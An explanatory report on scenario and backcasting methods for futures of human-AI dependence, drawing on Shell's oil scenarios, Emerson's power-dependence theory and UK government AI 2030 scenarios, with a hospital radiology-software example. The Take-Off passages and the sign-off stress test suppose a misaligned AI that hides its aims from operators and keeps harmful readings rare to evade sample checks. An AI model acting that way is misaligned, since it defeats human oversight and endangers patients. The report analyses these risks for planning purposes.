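# Scenario methods for exploring futures in which humans and advanced AI depend on each other

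## What is a scenario, and what is mutual dependence between humans and AI?

Companies, ministries and research groups use scenario methods when they cannot predict how something will develop. They describe several ways it could go, then use these descriptions to test a plan, question their own assumptions, or look for a route to an outcome they want. The methods grew out of American military research and, later, business planning, and people now apply them to energy, climate, public health and artificial intelligence. Some AI scenarios explore how far people and advanced AI systems will come to depend on each other, and on what terms. People use both "scenario" and "dependence" loosely in everyday speech.

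### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast is a claim about what will happen. The most useful forecasts include a date and a probability, so that people can check them. For example, a forecaster might say there is a 70 per cent chance that by the end of 2035 software will read most chest X-rays in British hospitals without a doctor. That will either happen or not, and if the forecaster makes many such claims, we can score them by comparing their probabilities with the outcomes.

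A scenario is a coherent description of a possible future and how it could come about, without a claim that it will happen. For example, a scenario might describe how a shortage of radiologists (the doctors who interpret scans) led hospitals to buy software that interprets scans, how insurers came to accept its readings, how medical students then chose other specialties, and how all this affected the hospitals when the software failed one winter. The scenario is good if its steps follow plausibly from one another and a hospital planner learns something from them, even if the events never happen.

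Pierre Wack, who led scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s, thought forecasts were dangerous because they are often right. Wack (1985) argued in *Scenarios* that forecasters usually assume tomorrow's world will look much like today's, so they fail to anticipate big shifts, which is when a company needs them most. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982; it shrank by 1.8 per cent. Wack still thought that some developments could be predicted. After heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, for example, anyone can predict high water downstream some days later. He called such developments "predetermined elements" and wanted planners to separate them from what is uncertain.

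Researchers disagree about how broadly to define "scenario". In *Scenario types and techniques*, Börjeson and colleagues (2006) include some predictive work because many practitioners do, though they acknowledge that early developers of the method would have objected. Their typology is based on three questions a user might want answered, each with two versions. The arts and research network FoAM lists the six versions by name; the examples about scan-reading software are this report's own.

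| Question | Kind of study | Two versions | Asked about scan-reading software |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will happen? | Predictive | Forecast; what-if | How many hospitals will use it by 2035? How many if the price halves? |
| What can happen? | Exploratory | External; strategic | What could regulators and suppliers do that a hospital cannot control? What could follow if the hospital itself stops hiring radiologists? |
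| How can a target be reached? | Normative | Preserving; transforming | How could the present set-up deliver every reading within an hour? If it cannot, what would have to replace it? |

In the narrower usage, the top row holds forecasts and only the other two hold scenarios. An exploratory scenario starts from the present and asks what could happen. A normative scenario starts from a future that somebody wants, and the main normative method, backcasting, works backwards from that future to the present. The narrower usage is practical because readers who mistake an exploratory scenario for a forecast will blame its author for predictions the author never made.

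### Possible, plausible, probable, preferable

The three questions build on an older sorting of futures into possible, probable and preferable, which Börjeson and colleagues trace to the futurist Roy Amara, among others. Practitioners often add a fourth category, plausible. The question of who will read hospital scans in 2040 can illustrate these categories.

It is possible that no human being will read a scan anywhere. No law of nature rules it out, and "possible" asks for no more than that. A plausible future has to meet a higher standard: someone must be able to explain, from what people now know about medicine, software and hospitals, how the world would get there. A 2040 in which software reads the routine scans in rich countries and a few radiologists handle the disputed ones passes, since ordinary purchases and career choices could lead to it. Whether it is also probable is a claim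 about odds, and a person who calls it probable ought to be ready to say how probable. (Whether scenario writers should attach such numbers is a long-running dispute.)

Calling a future "preferable" is a value judgement, separate from whether that future is plausible or probable. Patients might prefer a 2040 in which software reads every scan and each region still trains enough radiologists to manage for a month without it. Keeping radiologists who are rarely needed costs money, so this future is plausible but perhaps not probable, and a hospital's finance director may not prefer it.

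Scenario planners rely most on plausibility. Jefferson (2022), Shell's former chief economist, writes in his memoir, *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, that the company's early scenarios "were not predictions but were intended to be plausible". But plausibility depends on who is judging. In 1972, many of Shell's managers found an ever-growing supply of oil entirely plausible, and the planners had to show them how much luck it would take.

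### Kahn, Wack and the oil shock

Scenarios entered corporate planning largely through Herman Kahn, a physicist who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, a research institute advising the American military. Kahn left RAND in 1961 and formed the Hudson Institute to sell its methods to companies. *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022), a history that draws on Wack's papers and British government records, reports that Shell became an early client. In 1967 Wack and another Shell planner, Ted Newland, took part in a Hudson exercise that looked ahead to the year 2000. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2020), which also draws on Wack's papers, finds that Shell wanted to test whether growth could continue forever. The exercise produced two worlds, a harmonious one of free trade and a "world of internal contradictions" with widespread protectionism and state intervention.

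By Wack's account, the Shell team then made progress by asking what each oil-producing country would want. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but could not usefully spend the income from pumping much more of it. Iran could expect its reserves to start shrinking within about five years, and would do better to raise prices than to expand production. Meanwhile, American, European and Japanese imports were climbing faster every year. In September 1972 the planners presented Shell's top management with two families of scenarios. In one, a supply disruption came in 1975, when a price agreement signed in Tehran was due for renegotiation. The other assumed that enough oil would somehow be available. One scenario in this second family required three "miracles": large finds in every oil province at once, producing countries content to run down their reserves for money they could not use, and no war, accident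 or surge in demand when no spare capacity remained.

After the embargo began in October 1973, a legend grew up around the scenarios. The management magazine strategy+business credits them with warning Shell's directors of the 1973 crisis, the 1979 price shock, the 1986 oil market collapse and the fall of the Soviet Union. Shell (2013), a retrospective on four decades of scenarios, puts the financial gains from the 1973 set in the billions of dollars.

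The records and memoirs support a more modest claim. The planners did warn of a crisis before it came. In a paper of May 1973, which Jefferson describes, Shell urged governments to attend to a threat to the whole industrialised world. But the 1972 scenarios had the date wrong by two years, and the highest oil price in the scenario book of January 1973 was $6.15 a barrel, which the actual price soon far exceeded. Accounts also differ on when "the Rapids", the name by which the scenarios became famous, was first used. Wack attaches it to his work of 1973, whereas Jefferson says it first appeared in October 1974, a year after the embargo.

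Wack himself reports that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the warning in the 1972 scenarios, and that the embargo convinced the remaining doubters. The historian Bretton Fosbrook questions whether the scenarios changed Shell's operations at all, but Turnbull, who read Wack's papers, thinks they did have influence. Jefferson describes a case where a scenario clearly influenced Shell, with poor results. A 1971 scenario with far more coal and nuclear power helped lead Shell to buy half of a nuclear reactor business in 1973. Shell gave up its share in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably.

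The planners' forecasting record was middling, since they understood the mechanism but missed the date and the price. Yet a forecast was central to these celebrated scenarios. By 1973 Wack regarded the disruption as certain ("we knew it would happen") and left open only its timing, its size and how everyone would react. Defenders' reply that prediction was never really the point, as an article in the Harvard Business Review (2013) puts it, is therefore a little too convenient.

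### What it means to depend on someone

The Shell planners' analysis of the oil market was largely an analysis of dependence, since importing countries needed more oil each year and had fewer places to get it. Sociology already had a general theory of such situations. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) defined the dependence of an actor A on an actor B, written Dab, as rising with how much A values the goals that B helps A reach (A's "motivational investment") and falling as those goals become available to A outside the relation. Alternatives that take a lot of time and money to switch to do little to reduce dependence. Emerson specified only the direction of each effect and left the exact function to be determined by experiment.

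Power follows from dependence. Emerson defined the power of A over B, Pab, as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could potentially overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A:

Pab = Dba
Pba = Dab

On this account, power belongs to a relation rather than to either party alone, so the same firm can dominate its customers and be helpless before its own supplier. Subtracting one side's power from the other's gives what Emerson called the power advantage. Averaging the two sides' dependence on each other gives the relation's cohesion, which is roughly how tightly it binds them. Relations with the same power advantage can differ in cohesion. Casual friends and inseparable partners may both have a power advantage of zero, but only the partners have much power over each other.

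Mutual dependence means that each side needs the other for something it values and cannot easily get elsewhere. In one-sided dependence, one side needs the other far more than the other needs it.

### A hospital and its diagnostic AI

Imagine a hospital that employed twelve radiologists before it bought diagnostic software. Five years later, four remain to check the cases the software flags. The hospital needs several hundred scans read every day. It could switch to a rival product, but that would need six months of testing on the hospital's own machines. It could also rebuild its old department, but the eight doctors who left have jobs elsewhere. Suppose that giving up its current software would cost the hospital £3 million in total.

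The supplier needs the hospital's fees and its doctors' corrections, which help to improve the software. But it has 300 customers of about the same size, so losing this one would reduce its revenue by a third of one per cent and its supply of corrections by a similar share. The dependence is therefore one-sided. If the supplier raises its price, the hospital will complain but pay, up to roughly £3 million, when leaving becomes cheaper. It may take years for anyone to notice this imbalance, since power in Emerson's sense becomes visible only when one side demands something the other would rather not give.

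The AI system needs electricity, servers, maintenance and corrected readings, but only as a lift needs a cable. Emerson's actors are persons or groups with goals, and the example gives the software no goals of its own. If the hospital cancels the contract, the supplier bears the loss. Counting the AI itself as a party requires the further assumption that it pursues aims which people can help or hinder. This assumption is easy to make without noticing, because people use "the AI" to mean both a product and the company behind it.

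Emerson names four changes that would even out a lopsided relation, and the hospital could try any of them:

- It could want the service less, for instance by ordering fewer scans.
- It could cultivate alternatives, such as a second supplier under contract or radiologists who stay in practice.
- It could matter more to the supplier, perhaps as the prestigious site where each new version has its trial.
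- It could join the other 299 hospitals in a single buying group, so that the supplier has nobody else to sell to.

The buying group leaves the hospitals as reliant on the software as before, but makes the supplier just as reliant on them. This mutual dependence is not obviously comfortable, because either side could now ruin the other. Emerson was clear that balance does not cancel power. He also described "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its values so that the other's demands hurt less, while the balance stays the same. For example, hospital managers might stop caring whether anyone on the staff can still read a scan.

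### Licklider's symbiosis

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had given a friendlier account two years before Emerson. His *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) begins with the fig tree and the one insect that pollinates it. The insect's larva can feed only inside the tree, and the tree cannot reproduce without the insect. Licklider hoped that people and computers would come to work together as closely.

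Licklider based his case on the complementary abilities of people and computers. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers would run the models, plot the data and do the clerical work in between. In 1957 he tried to record his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs, converting figures. He was the only subject and admitted that he might not be typical. In diagnosis and pattern-matching he gave computers a "clearly secondary status". The imagined hospital reverses these roles and looks more like the "semi-automatic" systems that Licklider refused to call symbiotic, where the people who remain "are there more to help than to be helped".

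Complementary abilities do not guarantee lasting mutual dependence. Unlike an insect in symbiosis with a fig tree, a computer may learn to do its partner's share of the work, and Licklider expected that it would. He wrote that symbiosis was "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". An Air Force study group had guessed that machines could do much of the military's thinking alone by 1980. Licklider reckoned this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he said the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

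Emerson's definition helps describe the end of that interim. Once machines can supply the hypotheses and judgements that people used to supply, anyone who wants them can get them elsewhere and depends less on people. People's dependence on the machines need not fall, and if it doesn't, the relation becomes one-sided without anyone having intended it.

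## How is a set of contrasting scenarios built?

How much people come to rely on AI depends on several things nobody can yet predict, including how capable the systems become, how many companies supply them and how often they fail. A writer of a single scenario has to assume one outcome for each, so scenario planners write several contrasting ones. Much of the work is choosing which few futures to describe, because the possible combinations of outcomes multiply quickly.

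### Two axes, four stories

The most common method is simple enough to do on a sheet of paper. Suppose a group of hospitals wants to decide how many radiologists to train for 2035. Its planners list everything that could affect the answer and rate each item for importance and uncertainty. The ageing of the population is important, but demographers can project it fairly well, so it goes into every story as one of Wack's predetermined elements. The planners then choose two critical uncertainties, factors that are both very important and highly uncertain. They give each a pair of extremes, combine these into four possible futures, and write a story for each.

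Here they might choose whether regulators will let software report on a scan without a doctor, and whether hospitals can buy from one supplier or many:

| | One dominant supplier | Many suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor must confirm each reading | Hospitals keep their radiologists and pay what the supplier asks | Radiologists pick among cheap rival tools |
| Software may report alone | Departments close and the supplier sets the terms | Departments shrink, and hospitals switch when prices rise |

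The method is quick, and people can remember four stories. It works only if the two factors are reasonably independent. If regulators would never let software work alone while one company dominated the market, the bottom-left story would describe a future that cannot happen.

Keeping only two factors also has a drawback. Suppose three others matter: whether the software keeps improving, whether hackers can disable it, and whether young doctors still choose radiology. If each could go two ways, every box in the table holds eight futures (2 × 2 × 2), and the story describes just one of them, perhaps without its author noticing the choice. In the bottom-left box, departments might close because the software is excellent, or because hospitals are short of money and the software is passable. Training fewer radiologists looks sensible if the software is excellent but reckless if it is only passable.

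### Forty judgements about 32 futures

Morphological analysis uses more factors. The analyst lists every combination of their values and removes any combination that contradicts itself. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* is a clear example of the method. The office combined morphological analysis with workshops and consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government. It prepared the scenarios quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and published them in April 2025.

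The office started with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five factors: how capable AI would be, who would control it and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate. It then gave each factor two extreme outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI would only respond to requests under human oversight. At the high end, an early form of general intelligence would set its own goals and act in the physical world. The office acknowledged that these either-or choices were unrealistic, but it used them to cut down the list and put the detail back when it wrote the stories.

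Five factors with two outcomes each give 32 combinations:

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

It is hard to judge whether a whole future hangs together when it has five moving parts, so morphological analysis compares outcomes two at a time. Five factors make ten pairs of factors, and each of those has four pairs of outcomes:

(5 × 4) / 2 = 10
10 × 4 = 40

The experts therefore answer 40 small questions about whether two things could both be true in 2030. With five factors, this is no shorter than reading through the 32 combinations, but it quickly becomes shorter by comparison as factors and values are added. Six factors with five values each would give 15,625 combinations and only 375 pairs.

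Unsafe AI with high use is one pair an analyst might rule out. By the office's definitions, developers of "less safe" AI deploy it in new settings before they have fully evaluated it, and it can make biased decisions or produce harmful content. "Higher use" means that AI is part of daily life and the public feels positive about it. Experts at the workshops thought the public and businesses were unlikely to trust systems with safety concerns. An analyst who agrees can rule out the pair, along with every combination that contains it. The other three factors can still vary freely, so this removes eight futures and leaves 24. Ruling out another pair removes fewer than eight if some of its combinations are already gone. The office's checks left 13 combinations, and an analyst working only with pairs would have to rule out at least four pairs to get there. Four answers out of 40 can therefore remove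 19 futures, so a single wrong answer can exclude several by mistake.

Striking out this pair would probably be a mistake, because doing so assumes that people can tell when AI is unsafe. Unsafe AI could spread widely if a system hides its dangerous behaviour or competition forces firms to adopt it anyway. The updated set of scenarios in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes such a world. Most contradictions are claims about how people and companies behave, rather than matters of logic.

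The experts allowed some odd-looking pairs. They thought high capability fitted best with control by a few large firms, but in one of the final scenarios the most capable AI is open source.

### Voting for interesting futures

Experts then voted on the 13 combinations to help choose five that were sufficiently diverse and interesting:

- Unpredictable Advanced AI: open-source developers release powerful autonomous agents, and accidents, attacks and scientific breakthroughs follow.
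- AI Disrupts the Workforce: a few technology firms sell capable but narrow systems that replace workers, and the public turns against them.
- AI "Wild West": many different groups, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems, and criminals get tools made for them.
- Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge: a very general system spreads through the economy although nobody can test it for every use.
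- AI Disappoints: progress is slow, and investors move on to fusion energy and quantum computing.

Contrasting futures can expose a weakness in a policy even if none of them is especially likely. This is one answer to the objection that the vote rewarded interesting futures when a government should prepare for likely ones. A vote for the likeliest futures could easily have produced five versions of the same expectation, and a policy that passed all five would have had only one real test.

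The objection does limit what readers can infer from the set. Eight combinations passed the consistency checks but lost the vote, and a policy could fail in any of them. The five selected scenarios are also skewed towards difficult futures. None scores above 3 out of 5 for global cooperation, and the Government Office for Science deliberately left out largely favourable futures because it wanted hard problems on which to test policies. The number of scenarios that share a feature therefore reflects how people chose them and is little guide to how likely that feature is. In 2026 the office came close to treating such a count as a measure of likelihood when it reported that commercial and security pressures drive rapid adoption "in most futures", meaning most of the five it had selected, though it added that such findings were not predictions. A department with an important policy could also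 test it on one or two of the rejected combinations with little extra effort.

### What 32 members of the public thought

The research company Thinks presented the five finished scenarios to 32 people in three places. Each person attended one workshop in person and another online, and discussed how to rank safety, capability, use and constraints. Participants agreed that safety came first. They wanted AI to be useful, but were more comfortable giving up some capability than some safety. They feared mass unemployment, more sophisticated crime and weaker social ties, and worried that if AI failed, people would no longer have the skills to do the work themselves. They found benefits harder to picture, apart from medical research.

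This is weak evidence about British opinion because the sample was tiny and the participants had no favourable scenario to react to. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that the lack of a favourable scenario probably influenced them, but reports that they had expressed more concern than excitement before they saw the scenarios.

The organisers also had to widen one of the factors, "constraints", to include laws. The scenarios contain no new British regulation, so that officials can use them to test regulations, and a discussion on those terms would have excluded laws. Participants came to see constraints mainly as a way to achieve safety, and held government and regulators responsible for providing it.

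### The 2026 set

The office published its update in June 2026, working with the AI Security Institute and the technology ministry. It kept the five factors with small changes and added a sixth by separating the effect of AI on jobs from the amount of AI that people use. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every factor:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
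|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative to what the office considers plausible for 2030, so a 1 for capability still means AI well beyond that of 2026, and a 1 for adoption still means regular use by people and businesses. The scores are also rough. Slow Burn gets a 3 for access in the main text but a 2 in an annex.

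In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028. AI writes nearly all code, but skilled people remain better at open-ended work such as strategy and negotiation. In Slow Burn, public opposition, legal liability and patchy reliability lead organisations to give AI little autonomy, and defences against cyberattacks generally keep up. Open Frontier has the same capability score, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, nearly match the best closed ones. Businesses get cheap tools, and criminals can automate cyberattacks that last for weeks.

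In the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI progresses until it can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, social and legal pressures and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, most users rely on systems from two American companies, and firms automate whole roles. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. Unemployment and falling wages reduce consumer spending enough to cancel almost all the growth expected from AI.

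In Take-Off, AI outperforms human experts at almost all cognitive tasks from 2029. The leading system is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend. It hides this so well that its operators, who are in an arms race, have put it in charge of critical systems.

The slower scenarios come in pairs with equal capability, so a reader can see how much the other factors matter. Take-Off has no partner, and no scenario combines the highest capability with good security or strong cooperation, so a reader can't tell how much of the danger comes from the AI's ability and how much from the race to build it.

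The Government Office for Science again assumed no intervention by the UK government, which lets an official add a policy to a scenario and ask what would change. The assumption is difficult to maintain. The office had conceded in its earlier report that it was implausible for the government to do nothing before 2030. In Augmented Growth, the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance that includes the UK, have helped to establish shared safety standards. That would surely require a decision by British ministers, so anyone testing a British proposal for such standards would find part of it already in place.

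The office also declined to say how likely each scenario is, arguing that nobody can resolve deep uncertainty by collecting data or calculating probabilities. It did forecast some individual features. For example, it expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, and says AI systems will "likely operate even more autonomously" by 2030.

### What had aged badly by 2026

AI Disappoints, the scenario at the low end of the first set, aged worst. In it, the AI of 2030 still struggles with multi-step tasks, and only a few organisations have put semi-autonomous agents to use. But by February 2026, leading models could complete software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, succeeding around half the time, according to figures from the testing organisation METR cited by the Government Office for Science. AI tends to do better on software than on other tasks, but the scenario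 had already become hard to believe. Written in 2023, it also had an "AI bust" in 2025 as its turning point, whereas external funding for AI companies rose by more than 200 per cent that year. Slow Burn, which replaces AI Disappoints, moves the market correction to 2028.

The capability scale also shifted. The "Wild West" scenario scored 3. Its successor, Open Frontier, scores 1 even though its systems can do more, because progress that counted as middling in 2023 now counts as a slowdown. In 2023 the office treated superintelligence as a "wildcard", a shock it thought possible but not likely by 2030, and left it out of the main scenarios. Take-Off, one of the new main scenarios, includes much of what superintelligence would involve, such as AI that speeds up its own improvement, but not a system that beats every human at everything.

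The office also corrected the score for use, raising it from 3 in AI Disrupts the Workforce to 5 in Transformation Economy, because AI could hardly displace so many workers unless a great many firms adopted it. The consistency checks could not catch this flaw in the original 2023 analysis because they only compare one factor with another, and jobs and use belonged to the same factor.

The factors held up better than the scenarios built from them, and the office concluded that the factors still captured the main uncertainties. But the updated set no longer covers very capable AI that anyone can download, so a department worried about that would have to write its own scenario. The update merged Unpredictable Advanced AI, the scenario about powerful open-source agents, into Take-Off, where developers have stopped releasing their models openly. In the 2026 set, every scenario that scores above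 3 for access scores 1 for capability. Yet the office reports that open-weight models were matching closed ones after about three months.

### Sets with fewer factors

The simplest design varies only AI capability. Four trajectories to 2030, from a halt in progress to rapid acceleration, would help someone who only needs to know what AI might be able to do. The Government Office for Science presents its three capability trajectories separately for this kind of use. But varying only capability misses other differences between futures. AI is equally capable in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, yet one world is fairly secure and the other is under frequent attack.

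The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, built five scenarios on two factors, the pace of AI progress and the concentration of control over it. A two-by-two grid allows only four scenarios, so at least one factor needs a middle value, or two of the scenarios must differ in some other way. Pace and concentration suit the study of power because the number of suppliers affects how easily a customer can leave. They are less useful for studying work, because whether firms use AI to produce more with the same staff or to cut staff is a separate uncertainty. That uncertainty accounts for much of the contrast between Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy.

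### Testing a rule that doctors must sign off

Stress-testing means checking how a policy would perform in each scenario. The Government Office for Science advises officials to identify what in each scenario would help or hinder the policy, work out who would gain or lose, and then decide what to start, stop or change today.

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios by taking high capability as given and keeping Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that the existence of advanced AI was not in doubt and that its main question was how the UK would use it. It checked its versions in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. Narrowing the set saved effort but left out both futures in which progress slows, so the exercise could not show what happens to a health service that spends heavily on AI and gets less than it paid for.

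One possible rule is that a doctor must sign off every medical decision made with AI. If the imagined hospital with four remaining radiologists needs 400 scans read a day, each radiologist signs off 100, which allows just under five minutes per scan in an eight-hour day.

The rule suits Augmented Growth. AI systems generally act as intended, and people still review most of their output, so the hospital would hardly have to change its routine. Problems would build up slowly as AI erodes many workers' skills, leaving many unable to do their jobs properly when the systems fail. A radiologist who has spent years confirming the software's readings may have little independent opinion to offer when it makes a mistake. The rule also ties the number of scans to the number of doctors, so patients wait longer.

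In Take-Off, the same rule could do harm. People there nominally approve important decisions, but they almost always accept recommendations that they struggle to understand. Suppose the hospital has kept a single radiologist to satisfy the law, and she has 72 seconds per scan. Her signature reassures patients and may shift the blame for errors from the supplier to her, but she catches very few of them. If the software runs on the misaligned system, she could not learn from years of excellent readings when to refuse one. Recruitment of junior staff has collapsed in many sectors, so there may be nobody training to replace her.

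In both futures the doctor can comply with the rule without exercising any judgement. The government could tighten the rule by capping how many scans a doctor may sign off in a day, and by making doctors read a random sample before seeing the software's answer. This would probably be enough in Augmented Growth, where the aim is to maintain skills and catch ordinary errors. It would help less in Take-Off, because a deceptive system could keep its harmful readings rare. If it made ten harmful readings a year and doctors independently read one scan in fifty, they would have about an 18 per cent chance of catching at least one.

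A hospital in Take-Off would be safer if it could keep working with the software switched off. The same ability would help in Augmented Growth whenever the system failed. But radiologists take years to train, so a government that wanted enough of them in 2030 would have to fund the training posts well before it knew which future it was in.

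## How does backcasting work from a desired future to the present?

Backcasting is the main method for building normative scenarios. A health ministry that must act before it knows which scenario will come true could use it by deciding what it wants hospitals to look like in 2045, then working out what has to happen first.

Suppose a region wants software to read every scan in 2045, but also wants enough radiologists to manage for a month if the software fails. It needs 60 radiologists and expects only 20 of its current ones to still be working, so 40 more must qualify. If specialist training takes five years and local hospitals can teach four new trainees a year, the region needs ten annual intakes, the first in 2031 and the last in 2040. The ministry therefore has to secure funding by about 2030. A planner who started from the present would see hospitals cutting radiologist jobs and would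 probably project further cuts.

### From energy forecasts to residents' choices

In the 1970s, energy forecasters usually extrapolated past growth in consumption and concluded that countries would need many more large fossil-fuel and nuclear power stations. The American energy analyst Amory Lovins objected in 1976 that future demand depended mainly on current policy. If he was right, every demand forecast already assumed some policy, so a government could not use it as a neutral basis for choosing policy. Lovins proposed describing one or more desirable energy futures and working back to the policies that would produce them. He called this "backwards-looking analysis", according to *Backcasting for a sustainable future* (Quist, 2007), a Delft doctoral thesis that traces the method's history.

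The Canadian researcher John Robinson coined the term "energy backcasting" in 1982 and turned Lovins's principles into six steps. In the version he published in 1990, the analyst sets objectives, turns them into specific targets, describes the present system, lists the outside factors that affect it, builds the scenario and studies its impacts. For energy, the central task was to model the whole economy in the final year and derive its energy demand. Robinson wanted to compare how feasible different futures were and what each would mean for society and the environment, rather than produce blueprints. He also pointed out that an analyst can work back from a future that people want to avoid. His steps did not specify who should choose the goals.

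Dutch researchers began involving companies, officials and campaign groups in the early 1990s, through a government programme called Sustainable Technology Development. Even so, senior people in ministries and industry had approved the programme's main target before the individual projects began. The target comes from a simple equation:

I = P × A × T

Here I is humanity's total environmental impact, P is population, A is affluence per person, and T is the impact of producing one unit of affluence. The programme's planners assumed that by 2050 the population would double and affluence per person would grow fivefold, and they wanted the total impact to halve:

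0.5 = 2 × 5 × T
T = 0.05

Each unit of consumption would therefore have to cause only a twentieth of its earlier impact. The calculation shows how much improvement technology would have to deliver, but gives no reason to think it can. Longer chains of backward reasoning often also specify what must happen without giving reasons to think it can.

Robinson later involved the public more directly in what he called "second generation backcasting" (2003). Residents of the Georgia Basin in western Canada used a computer model to build futures for their region. They looked at the consequences of their choices and changed those choices if they disliked the result.

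### Five steps

Quist and his colleague Philip Vergragt reviewed these variants in 2006, and Quist's thesis sets out a general version with five steps. The radiology example shows what each involves:

1. Agree on the problem and the goals. The region's hospitals, doctors and patients might agree that they fear losing the skill of reading scans.
2. Describe the desired future, here the hospitals of 2045 with their software and their 60 radiologists.
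3. Work backwards from it, asking what would have to change and who would have to act.
4. Fill in the details and draw up an agenda, for instance by costing the training posts and rehearsing a week without the software.
5. Persuade organisations to adopt the agenda, and help them to keep going.

Groups often return to an earlier step, perhaps because the costs in step 4 make them reconsider the vision. Quist wants participants from companies, research bodies, government and the public, including public interest groups. They know things the analysts don't, and the agenda will fail if the organisations that must carry it out ignore it.

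The third step, working backward from the desired future, gives backcasting its name, but Quist found it the least developed part of the method. Of the four versions he compared closely, two had no separate backward step, and the other two had one but didn't specify a technique for it. A group can therefore develop its vision carefully and then improvise the steps for reaching it.

### When trends are part of the problem

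The Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg made the best-known case for backcasting in 1996. He argued that forecasters base their work on dominant trends, so they are unlikely to find solutions that break those trends. People's sense of what is possible or reasonable can also keep them from considering real change. He thought backcasting was most useful for complex, persistent problems that call for major change, where present trends are part of the problem and markets fail to deal with the side effects. The time horizon must also be long enough for radical alternatives to develop.

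The radiology example meets most of these conditions. Each hospital saves money by employing fewer radiologists, while the loss of skill harms the whole region. Each radiologist who leaves also makes the hospitals more dependent on the software. But a hospital deciding how many scanners to buy next year doesn't need backcasting, because an ordinary demand forecast will work better.

Dreborg's argument is a good reason to look beyond present trends, but planners still have to take those trends seriously, since they usually persist because somebody benefits from them. The Swedish researchers Mattias Höjer and Lars-Göran Mattsson suggested in 2000 that planners use forecasts and backcasts together. Planners would first compare the desired future with the most reliable forecasts and turn to backcasting if the forecasts made that future look unlikely. They would then check whether the route to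 it was physically and socially feasible, using models to estimate the effects of each measure.

Recent work on AI also combines backcasting with other methods. CEPS (2025), a think tank in Brussels, mapped several ways AI could change European innovation and labour markets by 2045, and treats backcasting as a way to examine the choices that would lead to one of them. RAND (2025) describes a June 2024 workshop that paired backcasting with history. This combination seems sensible because past transitions give planners some idea of how long a step might take.

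### Sixteen experts in Hungary

In the summer of 2022, researchers in Budapest asked a panel of sixteen people to imagine the best possible AI of 2060 and work back from it. Köves, Feher and colleagues (2024) report in *Entangled AI* that they searched leading journals and found no earlier backcasting project on the future of AI in general. All the participants had some professional connection with AI or technology. Nine worked at least partly in universities and seven at least partly in business. The panel included a lawyer, an ecological economist, developers from the energy and car industries, a journalist and the head of a non-profit that promotes open-source knowledge.

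The workshop's organisers defined AI broadly, as the ability of a machine, computer or software to achieve complex goals. Köves, Vicsek and colleagues (2023) explain in *Artificial intelligence serving the future* that the organisers gave the workshop the same title so that participants would consider the environment as well as people.

The panel met for two one-day workshops. At the first, participants moved between small groups and wrote short headlines about an ideal future, under themes the organisers had chosen. The researchers combined the headlines into a single vision, which the participants reviewed before the second workshop. In all, the panel spent an hour brainstorming and five hours developing the vision.

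Over four hours at the second workshop, small groups set goals for 2060 in four areas, then identified steps for 2050, 2040 and 2025. They used a modified "futures wheel", a diagram that normally has a change at the centre and its consequences around it. The panel was therefore using a tool designed for thinking forwards to work backwards, which fits Quist's complaint about the third step. The article describes the goals in more detail than the intermediate steps, for which it gives only the dates.

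The researchers then spent ten hours, as long as all the panel's sessions combined, drawing a systems map, a diagram whose arrows show how factors affect one another and where effects feed back on themselves. Participants did not draw the map, but the researchers tried to include only relationships that had come up in the discussion.

### The future the panel wanted

In the panel's vision, AI is part of people's surroundings, much as nature is. It "does not exist independently, but in close interaction with humanity", and it reflects the values of the people who use it. If they use it to seek profit, for example, it will reproduce the conditions that lead to profit. The combined environmental burden of people and AI must stay within what the planet can bear.

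Köves and colleagues named this vision "entangled AI", borrowing a term from quantum physics that the participants had not used. The metaphor fits badly, and "interdependent AI" would have been a better name, because people, AI and nature constantly affect one another in the vision. Measurements on entangled particles are correlated, but nobody can use one particle to send a signal to the other.

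Individual well-being, meaning how people themselves judge their quality of life, is at the centre of the map. Ten factors affect it directly, and the panel treated it as the purpose of the whole system. The other main aims are ecological sustainability, social justice, social well-being and social resilience. The researchers classed factors as preconditions if they had arrows leading out but none leading in. The main ones are:

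- People respect the Earth's capacity to regenerate. An AI system that calculates someone's carbon footprint achieves nothing if that person doesn't care.
- People keep overseeing how AI develops, even though the panel assumed that AI would be fully able to develop itself.
- Knowledge about AI is open to everyone, including who made a system and for what purpose.
- People can take part in collective decisions.
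- Society rewards useful activity beyond paid work, so that people can be "human beings rather than human doings".

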